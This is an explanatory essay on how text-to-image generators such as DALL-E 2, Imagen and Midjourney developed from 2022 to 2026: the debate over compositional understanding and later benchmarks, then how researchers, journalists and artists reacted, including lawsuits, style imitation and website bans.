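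Other researchers offered explanations, some of them joking. Perhaps Imagen had the wrong training pictures, or enough common sense to reject the idea, or had learned how such things are usually arranged. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, showed that a more carefully worded prompt did produce a horse riding an astronaut. This might seem to settle the matter in Imagen's favour, but Marcus made it part of his argument:

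1. Imagen fails when the prompt is simply "a horse riding an astronaut".
2. It succeeds with a more specific prompt for the same scene, so it is able to draw the scene.
3. The fault therefore lies in the connection between the words and the picture, rather than in the drawing.
4. A system that understood a plain request for something it could draw would draw it.
5. So Imagen does not understand "a horse riding an astronaut".
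6. Its success with "an astronaut riding a horse" is then doubtful evidence of understanding too, because something like keyword matching would give the same result.

Marcus argued that even if people got the picture they wanted once they learned how to ask, this didn't show that Imagen had a deep understanding of language, as Google's publicity said. He thought it almost certainly did not. He treated whether a skilled user can coax a particular picture out of Imagen as a separate question, which matters to artists, and his answer to it was "a definite maybe".

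That is a fair answer to the publicity. But Marcus went too far when he said the reworded prompt disproved all the rival explanations. If Imagen had learned a strong expectation about who rides whom, that expectation could easily override a short prompt and still give way to a more specific one. This fits his sixth step, but it makes understanding a matter of degree. Imagen may have responded to word order too weakly, not ignored it, and a later model might respond more strongly.

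Marcus had a reason for expecting the problem to last. Linguists represent a sentence as a tree that shows which words belong together and who does what to whom. Systems like Imagen represent it as a string, and nothing in their design makes them work out the tree. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of negation, counting and spatial relations, makes the related argument that systems designed to produce plausible pictures are badly suited to discrete logic. But this reasoning doesn't prove the problem is permanent, because today's language models also take strings as input and can usually identify who is riding whom.

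He acknowledged that he had little evidence and that his analysis might be wrong. Google had not let him try Imagen, so he relied on examples from its paper and from people with access.

### Gwern's forecast that scale would fix it

Earlier in May, before Google announced Imagen, Gwern had been much more optimistic about the same kinds of failure in DALL-E 2. In *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, Gwern went through a user's list of things DALL-E 2 did badly: anime, realistic faces, text in images and complicated scenes. Gwern thought OpenAI's own choices had caused the trouble with anime and faces, and that known techniques and larger models could fix the rest.

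Gwern blamed DALL-E 2's failures on complicated scenes mainly on the CLIP embedding, the list of numbers that the system turns into a picture. The embedding might record that a scene contains red, blue and two cubes without recording which cube is red. The part of the system that draws the picture then cannot recover the missing information.

The way CLIP learned to match captions to pictures helps explain why. If only one picture in a training batch shows a red cube and a blue cube, CLIP can find the right caption without representing which cube is on top. To learn the difference, it would need many pairs of pictures with the same objects in different arrangements, and such pairs are rare. Gwern noted that GLIDE, which didn't depend on CLIP's embedding, had done better at drawing a red cube on a blue one.

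The other cause was the small size of CLIP's basic text network, which had only about 60 million parameters and had learned from short captions. Gwern expected a large language model to do much better in its place.

The system's trouble with writing text in images seemed odd, because small specialised models could already do this and even the first DALL-E had been better at it. Gwern suspected the embedding again, along with a shortage of training pictures containing text. The system also splits captions into chunks, and when a chunk is a whole word, it isn't given the individual letters and has to learn the spelling from pictures in which the word is written.

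Gwern's forecast was unusually informative because it included causes that others could test. But it had no date, and Gwern acknowledged that even an obvious fix for text might not arrive for a long time.

Imagen provided a partial test of Gwern's reasoning within weeks. It had no CLIP embedding, and its language model was about 75 times the size of CLIP's basic text network. It beat DALL-E 2 on Google's harder prompts, as that reasoning would suggest. But it still failed with the horse and the astronaut, so DALL-E 2's particular design was not the only cause of the problem.

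### What changed by 2025

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's test with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 model. They had to change 25 of the 75 prompts to get past its content rules. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation they could compare. For "on", "in" and "near", people accepted more than 80% of DALL-E 3's pictures on average, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

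They then swapped the roles in 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". The results got significantly worse, especially for "on", "in" and "chasing", but barely changed for "near" and "touching", where swapping the objects doesn't change the meaning. We would expect this if DALL-E 3 still relied partly on familiar arrangements, as Marcus suspected. A more direct check gave little support for this idea, since the correlation between a prompt's probability under a language model and how well the pictures matched the prompt was only 0.09. DALL-E 3 also did badly on most prompts that combined two relations.

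A public bet gives a rough timeline. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought solving them would take something close to human-level AI, and they bet $100 on the outcome. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best image model could handle three of five prompts, with ten attempts at each. One asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and the early pictures tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives these results:

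| Date | Model | Prompts correct, out of five | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander declared victory in September 2022, counting three of Imagen's results as correct, but had to withdraw the claim after Surge's professional raters disagreed. Models did improve as he expected, but much more slowly than he thought. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, but he found that it still failed on a longer prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder carrying a key in its mouth.

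In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but denied that this amounted to mastering compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have been in the training data, and that success on a few known examples can't establish a general ability. He asked GPT-4o for a line of five characters that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed all four times he tried.

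A month earlier, Marcus had tried the original test on Google's newest model, Imagen 4. He reports in *Image generation* that it scored zero out of four on horses riding astronauts, but the text in its images was far better. He now predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The forecast has a date, though people may disagree about what counts as easy.

### Which failures remain in 2026

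Garbled text has mostly gone from the best systems. Gwern wrote in a 2023 note that most researchers by then accepted that scale would fix it, and in a 2026 note that several generators can produce large amounts of accurate text and people have largely forgotten the problem. These notes assess Gwern's own forecast, but others have found much the same. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four systems on 48 difficult prompts. The top two, which scored 84.8 and 82.3 out of 100, lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes, while the two weaker systems garbled text more often.

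In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. One picture based on two famous test prompts doesn't show that the model can reverse relations in general, but simple requests now succeed most of the time. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right colours, numbers and positions, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models "have largely saturated basic prompt following" and score lowest on physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between objects.

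Generators have improved at negation but are less reliable at it. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six generators with prompts such as "a desk without a lamp". According to their automatic scoring, the unwanted thing stayed in the picture in 8% to 19% of cases, depending on the generator, and was only partly suppressed in another 9% to 25%.

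The umbrella problem also arises when a prompt mentions something that shouldn't be visible for another reason. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, asked for a coach "as fierce as a tiger" and got a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. They tested eight systems on 698 prompts in which something was absent, imagined, part of a comparison or hidden from view. The three proprietary systems made this mistake in at most 12% of pictures when the prompt simply ruled something out, but across all the prompts the eight systems made it in 41% to 73%. These rates overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers kept most of the prompts only after seeing a model fail on them. The usual automatic scores can miss this mistake, or even reward it, because they measure whether everything mentioned in the prompt appears.

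The hardest requests now set many exact conditions or require working out what the picture should contain before drawing it. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 of these, such as a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every condition in only 23.9% of the tasks that could be scored. The researchers had tried the prompts on five other leading models and discarded the easy ones, so this result doesn't mean that Nano Banana Pro fails three quarters of ordinary requests.

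They also tested having a language model rewrite the prompts, which raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that required a calculation, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, so working out what to draw had been much of the difficulty. The score did not rise on spatial and three-dimensional prompts.

More accurate pictures can still be less attractive. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that made its pictures by writing code for a web page, scored 40.5 on the same test, well ahead of every image model. But its pictures scored only 4.61 out of 10 on an automatic rating of visual appeal, against 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

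## How researchers and commentators reacted in 2022

Many of the people who wrote about DALL-E 2 and its rivals in 2022 were surprised, but by different things. Some had not thought a program could make such good pictures. Others had expected it to happen, but not so soon. Some had not expected the public to be using these systems so early, and some had assumed that machines would replace truck drivers well before illustrators. These surprises need not go together, since someone who had always expected photorealistic pictures on request could still be astonished to see them in 2022 rather than 2030.

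The value of a reaction as evidence also depends on what the person had already seen. Someone who had last looked at machine-made pictures in 2020 would have been amazed by DALL-E 2 in April 2022 even if pictures had improved steadily in between. Amazement from someone who had read the GLIDE paper over the previous Christmas would be stronger evidence of a sudden leap, because they had already seen nearly the same realism. The most useful reactions come from people who worked on image generation, especially those with early access to models.

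### How good the pictures were

Aaron Hertzmann, who had spent years writing painting software, wrote in May 2022 that the announcement of DALL-E 2 had "vexed" him. He was just finishing a paper on computational creativity, and parts of it now seemed obsolete. One example was its point that programs which build up a picture from simulated brushstrokes have fixed painting styles, which was "still technically true but now irrelevant". After asking DALL-E 2 for paintings of Seattle in several styles, including that of the French artist Odilon Redon, he decided that it was better than any painting algorithm he had developed and a better painter than he was.

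This is strong evidence of what an expert expected, because Hertzmann had written down his old view just before he had to give it up. He did not change his mind about whether a program could be an artist. Some researchers judge a program's creativity by how new and how good its output is. Hertzmann thought DALL-E 2 had already surpassed humans by those measures, and that it was wrong to judge creativity by output alone.

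Casey Newton, a journalist who covers technology companies, called DALL-E 2 a "radical leap forward" from the first version in *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, a June 2022 post in his newsletter Platformer. He had been seeing its pictures on Twitter for weeks, but the ones he requested himself impressed him most, and he kept swearing out loud and laughing. When he asked for a cinnamon bun with googly eyes, for instance, some of the buns had plastic eyes, some had eyes made from gaps in the frosting, and one had eyes made of smaller cinnamon rolls.

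Newton grouped DALL-E 2 with YouTube, Uber and Meerkat as technologies that divide the world into before and after. Meerkat, a live-video app, closed within two years of its launch, so such impressions do not reliably predict which technologies will matter.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told MIT Technology Review in April that every now and then DALL-E 2 generated something that made him gasp. He was talking about its best pictures, and he was promoting the model. Its existence can't have surprised him, since he had forecast such a model in December 2020 and his company had built it. On the day DALL-E 2 was announced, he told Kahn that it was an important step towards artificial general intelligence, because a program with human-level abilities would need to connect words with images.

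### How soon it happened

Aditya Ramesh, who invented DALL-E and co-invented DALL-E 2, told VentureBeat in January 2023 that he knew the technology would eventually be useful to consumers, "but I was still surprised by how quickly". He had thought DALL-E 2 would be just an update to the first model. Few people were better placed to predict the technology's progress, so his surprise is stronger evidence than a columnist's. But he was speaking nine months after the announcement, and he didn't say when he had originally expected it to be useful, so we can't tell how far off he was.

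In Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, a podcast interview from November 2022, the head of Stability AI said that while he was funding open-source art models, he had not expected anything near the current quality until at least 2023. He had thought it would take at least another couple of years to get models that were easy to use and compact enough to run on people's own devices. He was therefore wrong about quality by perhaps a year or less, and by more about ease of use and size.

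Mostaque also guessed that language models had recently gone from 80% to 90% of the way to where they needed to be, while image models had gone from 10% to 80% and then 90%. He made these numbers up on the spot, but a larger jump for image models could explain why pictures made a bigger impression than text.

In October 2022, Alex Irpan described the jump as "pretty discontinous" [sic]. He explained that diffusion had been gaining momentum and that classifier-free guidance was the key addition. The timing fits his explanation, since the scores improved most sharply with OpenAI's GLIDE, which used this guidance.

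Irpan was at least as struck by how quickly people had got used to the technology. Six months after the announcement, he had seen people insult a film poster by saying it looked like DALL-E's work. "This still feels crazy to me?" he wrote. He placed the technology about a third of the way up its growth curve and expected at least two more years of obvious improvements. He pointed to early research on generating sound, video and three-dimensional objects, and thought this work would reach the wider public in a year or two, before people were ready.

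A participant in an online discussion of DALL-E 2 suggested that this pattern arises because laboratories tend to time their announcements around the same few conferences. People become too alarmed in the week of the announcements and not alarmed enough a month later, when the new abilities seem normal. If the same news were spread evenly over the year, people might react more steadily.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tried DALL-E 2 for a few days in August and became obsessed with it, asking for images such as a suburban house shaped like a croissant. He wrote that AI progress was sometimes slow and steady and at other times felt like "the flick of a switch". He had used GPT-3 to write a book review for the newspaper the year before. In arguing that people should take AI more seriously, he also cited GPT-3, Copilot (a programming assistant) and AlphaFold (DeepMind's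 program for predicting the shapes of proteins).

Roose noted that progress had once been obvious mainly to people who read the research and went to conferences. Jack Clark, co-chair of Stanford's annual AI Index Report, told him that now even laypeople could sense the difference. Part of the change may therefore have been that outsiders could now see the progress.

Roose's column gives before-and-after figures from only one person, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst who studies AI risk. In 2020 she put the chance of AI transforming the economy and society by 2036 at 15%, and by 2022 she had raised it to 35%. She attributed the change to the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3 rather than to image generators.

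### Who would use it, and whose work it would affect

On 26 May 2022, New Scientist (2022) reported that some people expected illustrators and stock photographers to be out of a job soon. The magazine was more cautious, and thought that because of the systems' limitations it would "probably be a while" before the general public could use them. Midjourney opened to everyone less than seven weeks later, and Stable Diffusion followed in August. The prediction was vague, but it is better evidence of expectations than a later confession of surprise because it was published beforehand. The mistake was understandable, since OpenAI and Google were both keeping their systems from the public, and other companies only later released theirs.

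Newton was cautious too. He didn't think most people would use DALL-E 2 every day, though he expected people to find more and more uses for it in shops, social apps and offices.

People who were surprised by the order in which AI affected different jobs mostly attributed the mistaken expectation to someone else. In April, Altman attributed it to "the conventional wisdom" and took its failure as a reminder of how difficult it is to make predictions about AI. In October, Roose wrote in The New York Times' *A.I.-Generated Art Is Already Transforming Creative Work* (2022) that Silicon Valley futurists had believed creative workers were safe. "Well, an unexpected thing happened recently: A.I. entered the creative class," he wrote.

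In *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated*, published the following month, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attributed it to "the common view". They thought that difficult creative tasks were turning out to be far easier to automate than fairly simple programming. Their comparison of image generation with code generation partly reflects how much error each can tolerate. A picture with an odd shadow may still be usable, but a program with one wrong line may not run.

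These three accounts add little to what people had written before 2022, but they confirm that by the end of that year the standard story was that creative work was supposed to be the last to be automated.

### People who were unsurprised or unimpressed

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who had also led a research team at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that it had been "clear for years that this future was coming fast". He recalled telling a journalist in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any picture they wanted, such as Donald Trump taking a bribe from Putin with a smirk, and AI would produce it. If he remembered correctly, he predicted the systems' abilities very well and may even have expected them a little sooner than the roughly six years they took.

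Björn Ommer, whose research group in Germany developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, also remembered expecting the advance. In *Our societies needed to be prepared for synthesized images* (2023), an interview with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, he said it had "seemed obvious" that image generation would improve rapidly. He gave this as a reason for releasing the model, since people would learn more about synthetic pictures by making them than by being warned about them. He was speaking more than a year after the release, but his account still contrasts with that of Mostaque, who was paying for the computing and was surprised by the same model. Ommer's group would have seen its results much sooner.

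Others were unsurprised at the time, which is more convincing. In the same discussion about DALL-E 2, one commenter wrote that nobody should be surprised by the quality of the pictures, but wondered whether they would finally make the general public realise that human-level AI was coming. By May, Gwern was treating the model's faults as fixable with known techniques, and said that researchers had reached the limits of scaling in almost no area.

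Gary Marcus, who tested how well DALL-E 2 understood its prompts, admired its pictures but didn't think much of its intelligence. Newton was inclined to agree. He thought it was wrong to call the program creative, since it was only making "probabilistic guesses", yet its pictures affected him in the same way as something truly creative. Hertzmann would have preferred not to call such systems "artificial intelligence" at all. He described the method as basically statistical sampling, of the sort taught in introductory courses, done on an enormous scale. These disagreements were about what the pictures implied, and are compatible with the claim that the pictures were better than people had expected.

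Accounts that emphasised novelty call for caution for a different reason. In *Is DALL-E a Genius?*, an essay for the art publication e-flux, Kremer (2022) called what was happening "the first image-generation craze in human history". Kremer also wrote that generated pictures flooded the internet immediately after OpenAI released the first DALL-E in January 2021. OpenAI never let outsiders use that model, so Kremer seems to have merged the events of 2021 and 2022.

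Hertzmann liked how the book *Art in the After-Culture* described novelty as the dominant aesthetic of AI. In *Give this AI a few words of description*, the World Economic Forum's revised version of his essay, he compared the new pictures to the Lumière brothers' films of the 1890s, which amazed audiences because the images moved at all. If he was right, people reacted more strongly than the quality of the pictures warranted. People quickly got used to the pictures, which fits this explanation, but they also get used to inventions that remain useful, as they did with film.

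### How far the reactions can be trusted

The table is ordered roughly by how much each person could have seen before April 2022.

| Who | What they could have seen | What surprised them | When they said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh | OpenAI's unreleased models | How soon the model was useful | January 2023 |
| Sutskever | OpenAI's unreleased models | The best individual pictures | April 2022 |
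| Clune | Probably some of OpenAI's unreleased work | Nothing much | January 2023 |
| Ommer | His own group's models | Nothing much | November 2023 |
| Mostaque | Open-source models he funded | How soon it was good, cheap and easy to use | November 2022 |
| Irpan | Published research, perhaps some of Google's own | The size of the jump, and how fast people adjusted | October 2022 |
| Hertzmann | Published research | Quality and range of styles | May 2022 |
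| Roose | News coverage and publicly available tools | How suddenly abilities appeared | August 2022 |
| Newton | News coverage and publicly available tools | Quality | June 2022 |

Ramesh and Mostaque both had inside knowledge and still expected progress to take longer. Their surprise is the best evidence in these reactions that 2022 exceeded informed expectations. But nine people are too few to show what most researchers expected, and hardly any of them had recorded beforehand when they expected this progress.

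These commentators were also an unusual group. Hertzmann got access to DALL-E 2 through fellow researchers, Newton was invited after musing publicly about wasting countless hours on it, and OpenAI invited Roose too. All three described faults or risks, so access didn't stop them from criticizing it. However, people who were eager to try the program or had a large audience were more likely to get access and to write about it. People who tried it and were indifferent probably left no record.

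Selective sharing further distorted impressions of what the program could do. In June, OpenAI told Newton that the number of testers was in the low thousands. Each could make 50 requests a day, and each request now produced six pictures. If 2,000 testers had used their full allowance, they would have made 600,000 pictures a day. If only one in a thousand was astonishing, that would still be 600 a day, more than enough to fill a Twitter feed. A reader who saw only those couldn't tell how often the program succeeded.

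The makers had good reason to encourage astonishment. TechTalks' *DALL-E 2, the future of AI research, and OpenAI’s business model* (2022) reported that OpenAI's engineers and Altman ran a social media campaign alongside the announcement, posting the model's pictures on Twitter. Even saying "we didn't expect it to be this good" is good advertising. Ramesh may well have meant it, but his surprise should count for less than it would if he'd had nothing to promote.

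*Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Visuri and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 35 visitors to a public research event, who were not selected for their enthusiasm about AI. About a third had tried a text-to-image program, and they rated the technology's future importance to their own profession lower than the others did. Using the programs may have made them less impressed, but the most popular one among them was Craiyon, the free imitation of the first DALL-E, and only five had used DALL-E 2. When asked how the technology worked, respondents most often described something like finding existing images. People who believe this have less reason to be amazed when a program produces a picture of a croissant-shaped house.

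In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues analyzed about three million English-language tweets from over a million people. They used a language model to score each tweet from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and compared the results with what people in the same occupations usually posted. People in most occupations were more positive about image generators than in their ordinary tweets, with illustrators the clearest exception. However, a positive tweet doesn't necessarily mean that the person who wrote it was surprised.

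The researchers also looked at a random sample of tweets with AI hashtags. The share about art rose sharply in early 2022, around the time of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. But the number of people using these hashtags stayed about level until December, when it rose rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The image generators seem to have changed what people already posting about AI discussed, without leading many new people to post about it.

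## How artists and illustrators reacted in 2022

Some people who made or chose pictures for a living had assumed that their work was safe. In *Will DALL-E the AI Artist Take My Job?*, a 2022 article excerpted by the Barcelona institute InCom-UAB, a photo editor at New York Magazine admitted to never having worried about being replaced, because the job had seemed "too complex and messy — too human" for a computer. The photo editor had seen the first DALL-E as a novelty but found DALL-E 2 unnerving, partly because the job also involves finding or making pictures to match the descriptions that the magazine's editors provide. The photo editor decided to test whether DALL-E 2 could match artwork from the job, awarding it a round whenever it came close without much help.

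Others tried the technology and still expected little to change. For *Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists' Creative Works* (2022), Ko, Jo and colleagues interviewed 28 professionals in Korean, including a jewellery designer, a sculptor and an architect. None had used a text-to-image program before. The researchers let them try DALL-E and told them to think about what such tools could do, not about its current faults. Twelve thought they could use one to find reference pictures, but ten of them saw it as just another option. A visual-effects artist guessed that the only change would be some Pinterest users switching to a generator.

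Artists who objected complained that companies had used their pictures without consent, that users were imitating living artists, that clients would stop paying for illustrations, and that the output wasn't art. Resolving one of these complaints would not resolve the others. For example, a generator trained only on pictures used with the artists' consent could still put illustrators out of work.

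### Consent and the artists' lawsuit

In August 2022 the digital artist RJ Palmer tweeted that the new AI was "explicitly trained on current working artists" and wanted their jobs. In *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, Roose (2022) quoted the tweet to explain why artists resented image generators more than earlier digital tools. By posting work online to attract clients, artists might have helped train a competitor.

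A reader set out the argument in detail in a comment on *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022), an article by the technology writer Andy Baio:

1. Companies could not have built image generators without other people's pictures.
2. Anyone who needs someone else's property to build a commercial product should ask permission, and pay if the owner wants payment.
3. It doesn't matter that the finished model contains no pictures, because the company has already used them to build it.

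Another reader challenged the second step, arguing that people also look at pictures and then make their own, and nobody charges them for it. The first reader had already argued that people can't help learning from what they see, whereas a company chooses to collect pictures for a purpose.

Defenders of the generators also say that the models transform the pictures they learn from. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than 100 terabytes of pictures, but its file is about 4 gigabytes. That is less than two bytes per picture, which is too little to hold copies of them all. But this is an average, so the model may still have memorised particular pictures, especially any that appeared many times in the training data.

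By September 2022, Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator, had found her work in Stable Diffusion's training data and was campaigning about it. On 13 January 2023 she and two other artists, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt on behalf of artists generally. AI enthusiasts set up a website in reply, where they argued that transformative work doesn't violate copyright and compared the technology's opponents to "whittlers mad at power tools" (quoted in Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property*, 2024).

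The judge, William Orrick, dismissed some of the claims in 2023, including those about the artists' right to control commercial use of their identities, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023). In August 2024 he let the main copyright claims proceed. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, explains that he found two theories plausible: that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form, a question he left for later.

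The case has since grown. A *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), prepared by both sides' lawyers for a January hearing, lists eight plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski but no longer McKernan, and adds the software company Runway as a defendant. The trial was due to begin in September 2026, but that month Orrick extended the schedule for the second time that year. He will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can sue as a class and whether he can decide any of the case without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that there is now no trial date. Nearly four years after the artists sued, no court has decided whether training on their pictures broke the law.

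### Imitation of living artists

Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints dragons and wizards for games such as Dungeons & Dragons, became famous in 2022 because so many people used his name in prompts. It appeared about 93,000 times on Lexica, a website that had collected more than 10 million Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo each appeared about 2,000 times or less. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022) suggests that his name was popular because he had posted a lot of work online and an earlier generator had used his name in an example prompt. He had also added English descriptions to his pictures, which help blind people but also told the model what the pictures showed.

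At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for one of his pictures and found work that carried his name but wasn't his. He didn't blame the people typing his name into prompts, but after only a month he worried that in a year he wouldn't be able to find his own work. In 2023 he said imitations were burying his originals, according to PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off*.

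This complaint is stronger than one about influence because clients find illustrators by name, and people were now using those names in prompts to make substitutes. The usual reply is that nobody owns a style and that artists have always learned by copying one another. Judge Orrick partly agreed, writing that the plaintiffs had no protection over "gritty fantasy paintings" as such, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). But he let a claim against Midjourney go ahead because its use of the artists' names might lead people to think the artists endorsed it.

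By the autumn, an artist didn't have to be famous for a model to imitate their style. On 26 August 2022 Google announced DreamBooth, a method that could teach an existing model a new subject or style from a few pictures. Google withheld its code, but 11 days later a programmer published a version that worked with Stable Diffusion. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, used it to train a model on 32 pictures by the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. He gave away the model, with her name as the prompt word.

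Mengert told Baio that this felt invasive, and that she couldn't have agreed even if Kalu had asked, because clients such as Disney owned some of the pictures. She also thought the model had learned only her brushwork and colour, which she called the most superficial part of her art, and not the expressive characters people hired her for. Kalu thought what he had done was legal and the technology was inevitable, but he conceded that it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". He took her name off the model when he heard how she felt, and two days later he released one based on another artist.

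Artists could remove their work from future training data, but this didn't stop individuals. After Rutkowski asked Stability AI to remove his pictures, someone made a model specifically to imitate him, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. *Glaze* (2023) describes a technical defence, a program that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it:

minimise distance(F(x + d), F(x_T)), with |d| < p

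Here x is the original picture and d is the change made to it. F turns a picture into the features that a generator would learn from, and x_T is a copy of the picture redone in another style, such as Van Gogh's. Glaze looks for a d that makes the original's features resemble those of the copy, while p limits the change so that it doesn't bother a viewer. A model that trains on the altered picture should learn the wrong style. But Glaze can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded.

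In Japan, a company drew criticism even though it had tried to respect artists' consent. On 29 August 2022, RADIUS5 launched mimic, a service for illustrators to upload their own work and get new pictures in the same style. Five artists had agreed to help demonstrate it, and critics abused them online. Users also uploaded other people's pictures, which the rules forbade but the software didn't prevent. RADIUS5 suspended mimic that evening and later promised a version with better safeguards, according to Automaton's *New AI image generating service in Japan stirs debate*.

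Many Japanese artists responded with the phrase "No AI Learning". But Japan had changed its copyright law in 2018 to let developers train on copyrighted material without permission, according to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022). A generated picture could still infringe copyright if it was nearly identical to an existing one, and one lawyer thought this was a particular risk for programs trained on a single artist. Thirty illustrators later called for stronger protection.

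### Loss of income

A client can accept a generated picture that is worse than an illustrator's if it is good enough for the price, and Midjourney's cheapest plan worked out at five cents a picture. Simple jobs are the easiest to replace, and beginners learn the trade by doing them. One artist told the Glaze researchers that "junior positions will become extinct."

One reply is that clients pay for more than a picture. When U of T Magazine's *Can an AI Design a Magazine Cover?* tested DALL-E 2, the creative director and photo editor couldn't get anything close to a usable cover. The photo editor knew what she wanted but couldn't get the program to produce it. Strader's *DALL-E and the re-creation of the artist* describes a client who dropped DALL-E and hired a human artist. The artist had the impression that the program couldn't follow detailed instructions. These were limits of the 2022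 systems, which were bad at following complicated prompts, so they gave illustrators little reason for confidence about 2026.

The fastest change came in a Japanese market for adult illustrations. NovelAI, a company that made storytelling software, launched an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. Nine days later, 32 of the 54 illustration collections released on the online shop FANZA were labelled as AI work, most of them made with NovelAI. FANZA told sellers to label such work, and its competitor DLsite suspended sales of it, according to Automaton's *Japanese porn site sees large influx of AI-generated art* (2022). These figures count one day's new listings, not sales, so they don't show how much artists lost. But even if none of the AI collections sold, buyers now had to look past them to find the others.

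### The Colorado State Fair prize

Jason Allen, who ran a small games company in Colorado, began using Midjourney in the summer of 2022 because he wondered how it compared with the artists he hired. According to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*, he spent more than 80 hours adjusting prompts for a Victorian-style woman in a space helmet and made 900 pictures. He enlarged the best one with another AI program, had it printed on canvas, and entered it in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition as the work of "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney".

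*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won $300 and first place among emerging digital artists. When Allen posted the news in late August, many people accused him of cheating. He hadn't broken the rules, which allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology. The two judges hadn't known that Midjourney was an AI program, but they said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway.

The most serious objection to calling this art is that a program has no vision to express, however good its pictures look. Kelly made a similar argument in 2019. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter that had made this case, agreed but offered the best reply they could think of, that people still show intention when they choose a picture. Allen chose one out of 900, which is more than typing a sentence, but the program produced most of what viewers see in the picture, such as the folds of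 a dress.

The judges' statement therefore shows only that two people thought the picture deserved a prize whoever or whatever had made it. An artist who had spent years learning to paint folds could accept this and still think Allen belonged in a different competition.

Allen was blunter than his critics, telling Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." He also said people should direct their anger at companies that replaced artists. The US Copyright Office then refused to register his picture. 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* reports that he was still fighting that decision three years later because he wanted the legal protection other artists have for their work.

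### Bans by websites and the ArtStation protest

Websites that banned generated pictures had different reasons. Fur Affinity, a site for art about animal characters, raised a version of the consent objection on 5 September 2022, writing that AI programs "sample other artists' work to create content" (quoted in Flayrah's *Fur Affinity bans artworks generated by artificial intelligence programs*). Newgrounds, a site for home-made games and art, wanted to avoid a flood of generated pictures. It still let artists put their own characters in front of an AI-generated background if they disclosed it, according to TechSpot's *AI-generated images are drawing bans from some art communities*.

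Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, banned AI-generated images in September 2022 because of the legal risk. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, cited "unaddressed rights issues" and said the company had very few such images, according to Engadget's *Getty Images bans AI-generated art over copyright concerns*. The ban mainly protected customers, who could be sued over a picture they had licensed. Getty also sued Stability AI, alleging that it had copied more than 12 million photographs, and in April 2026 a judge let most of Getty's American case proceed.

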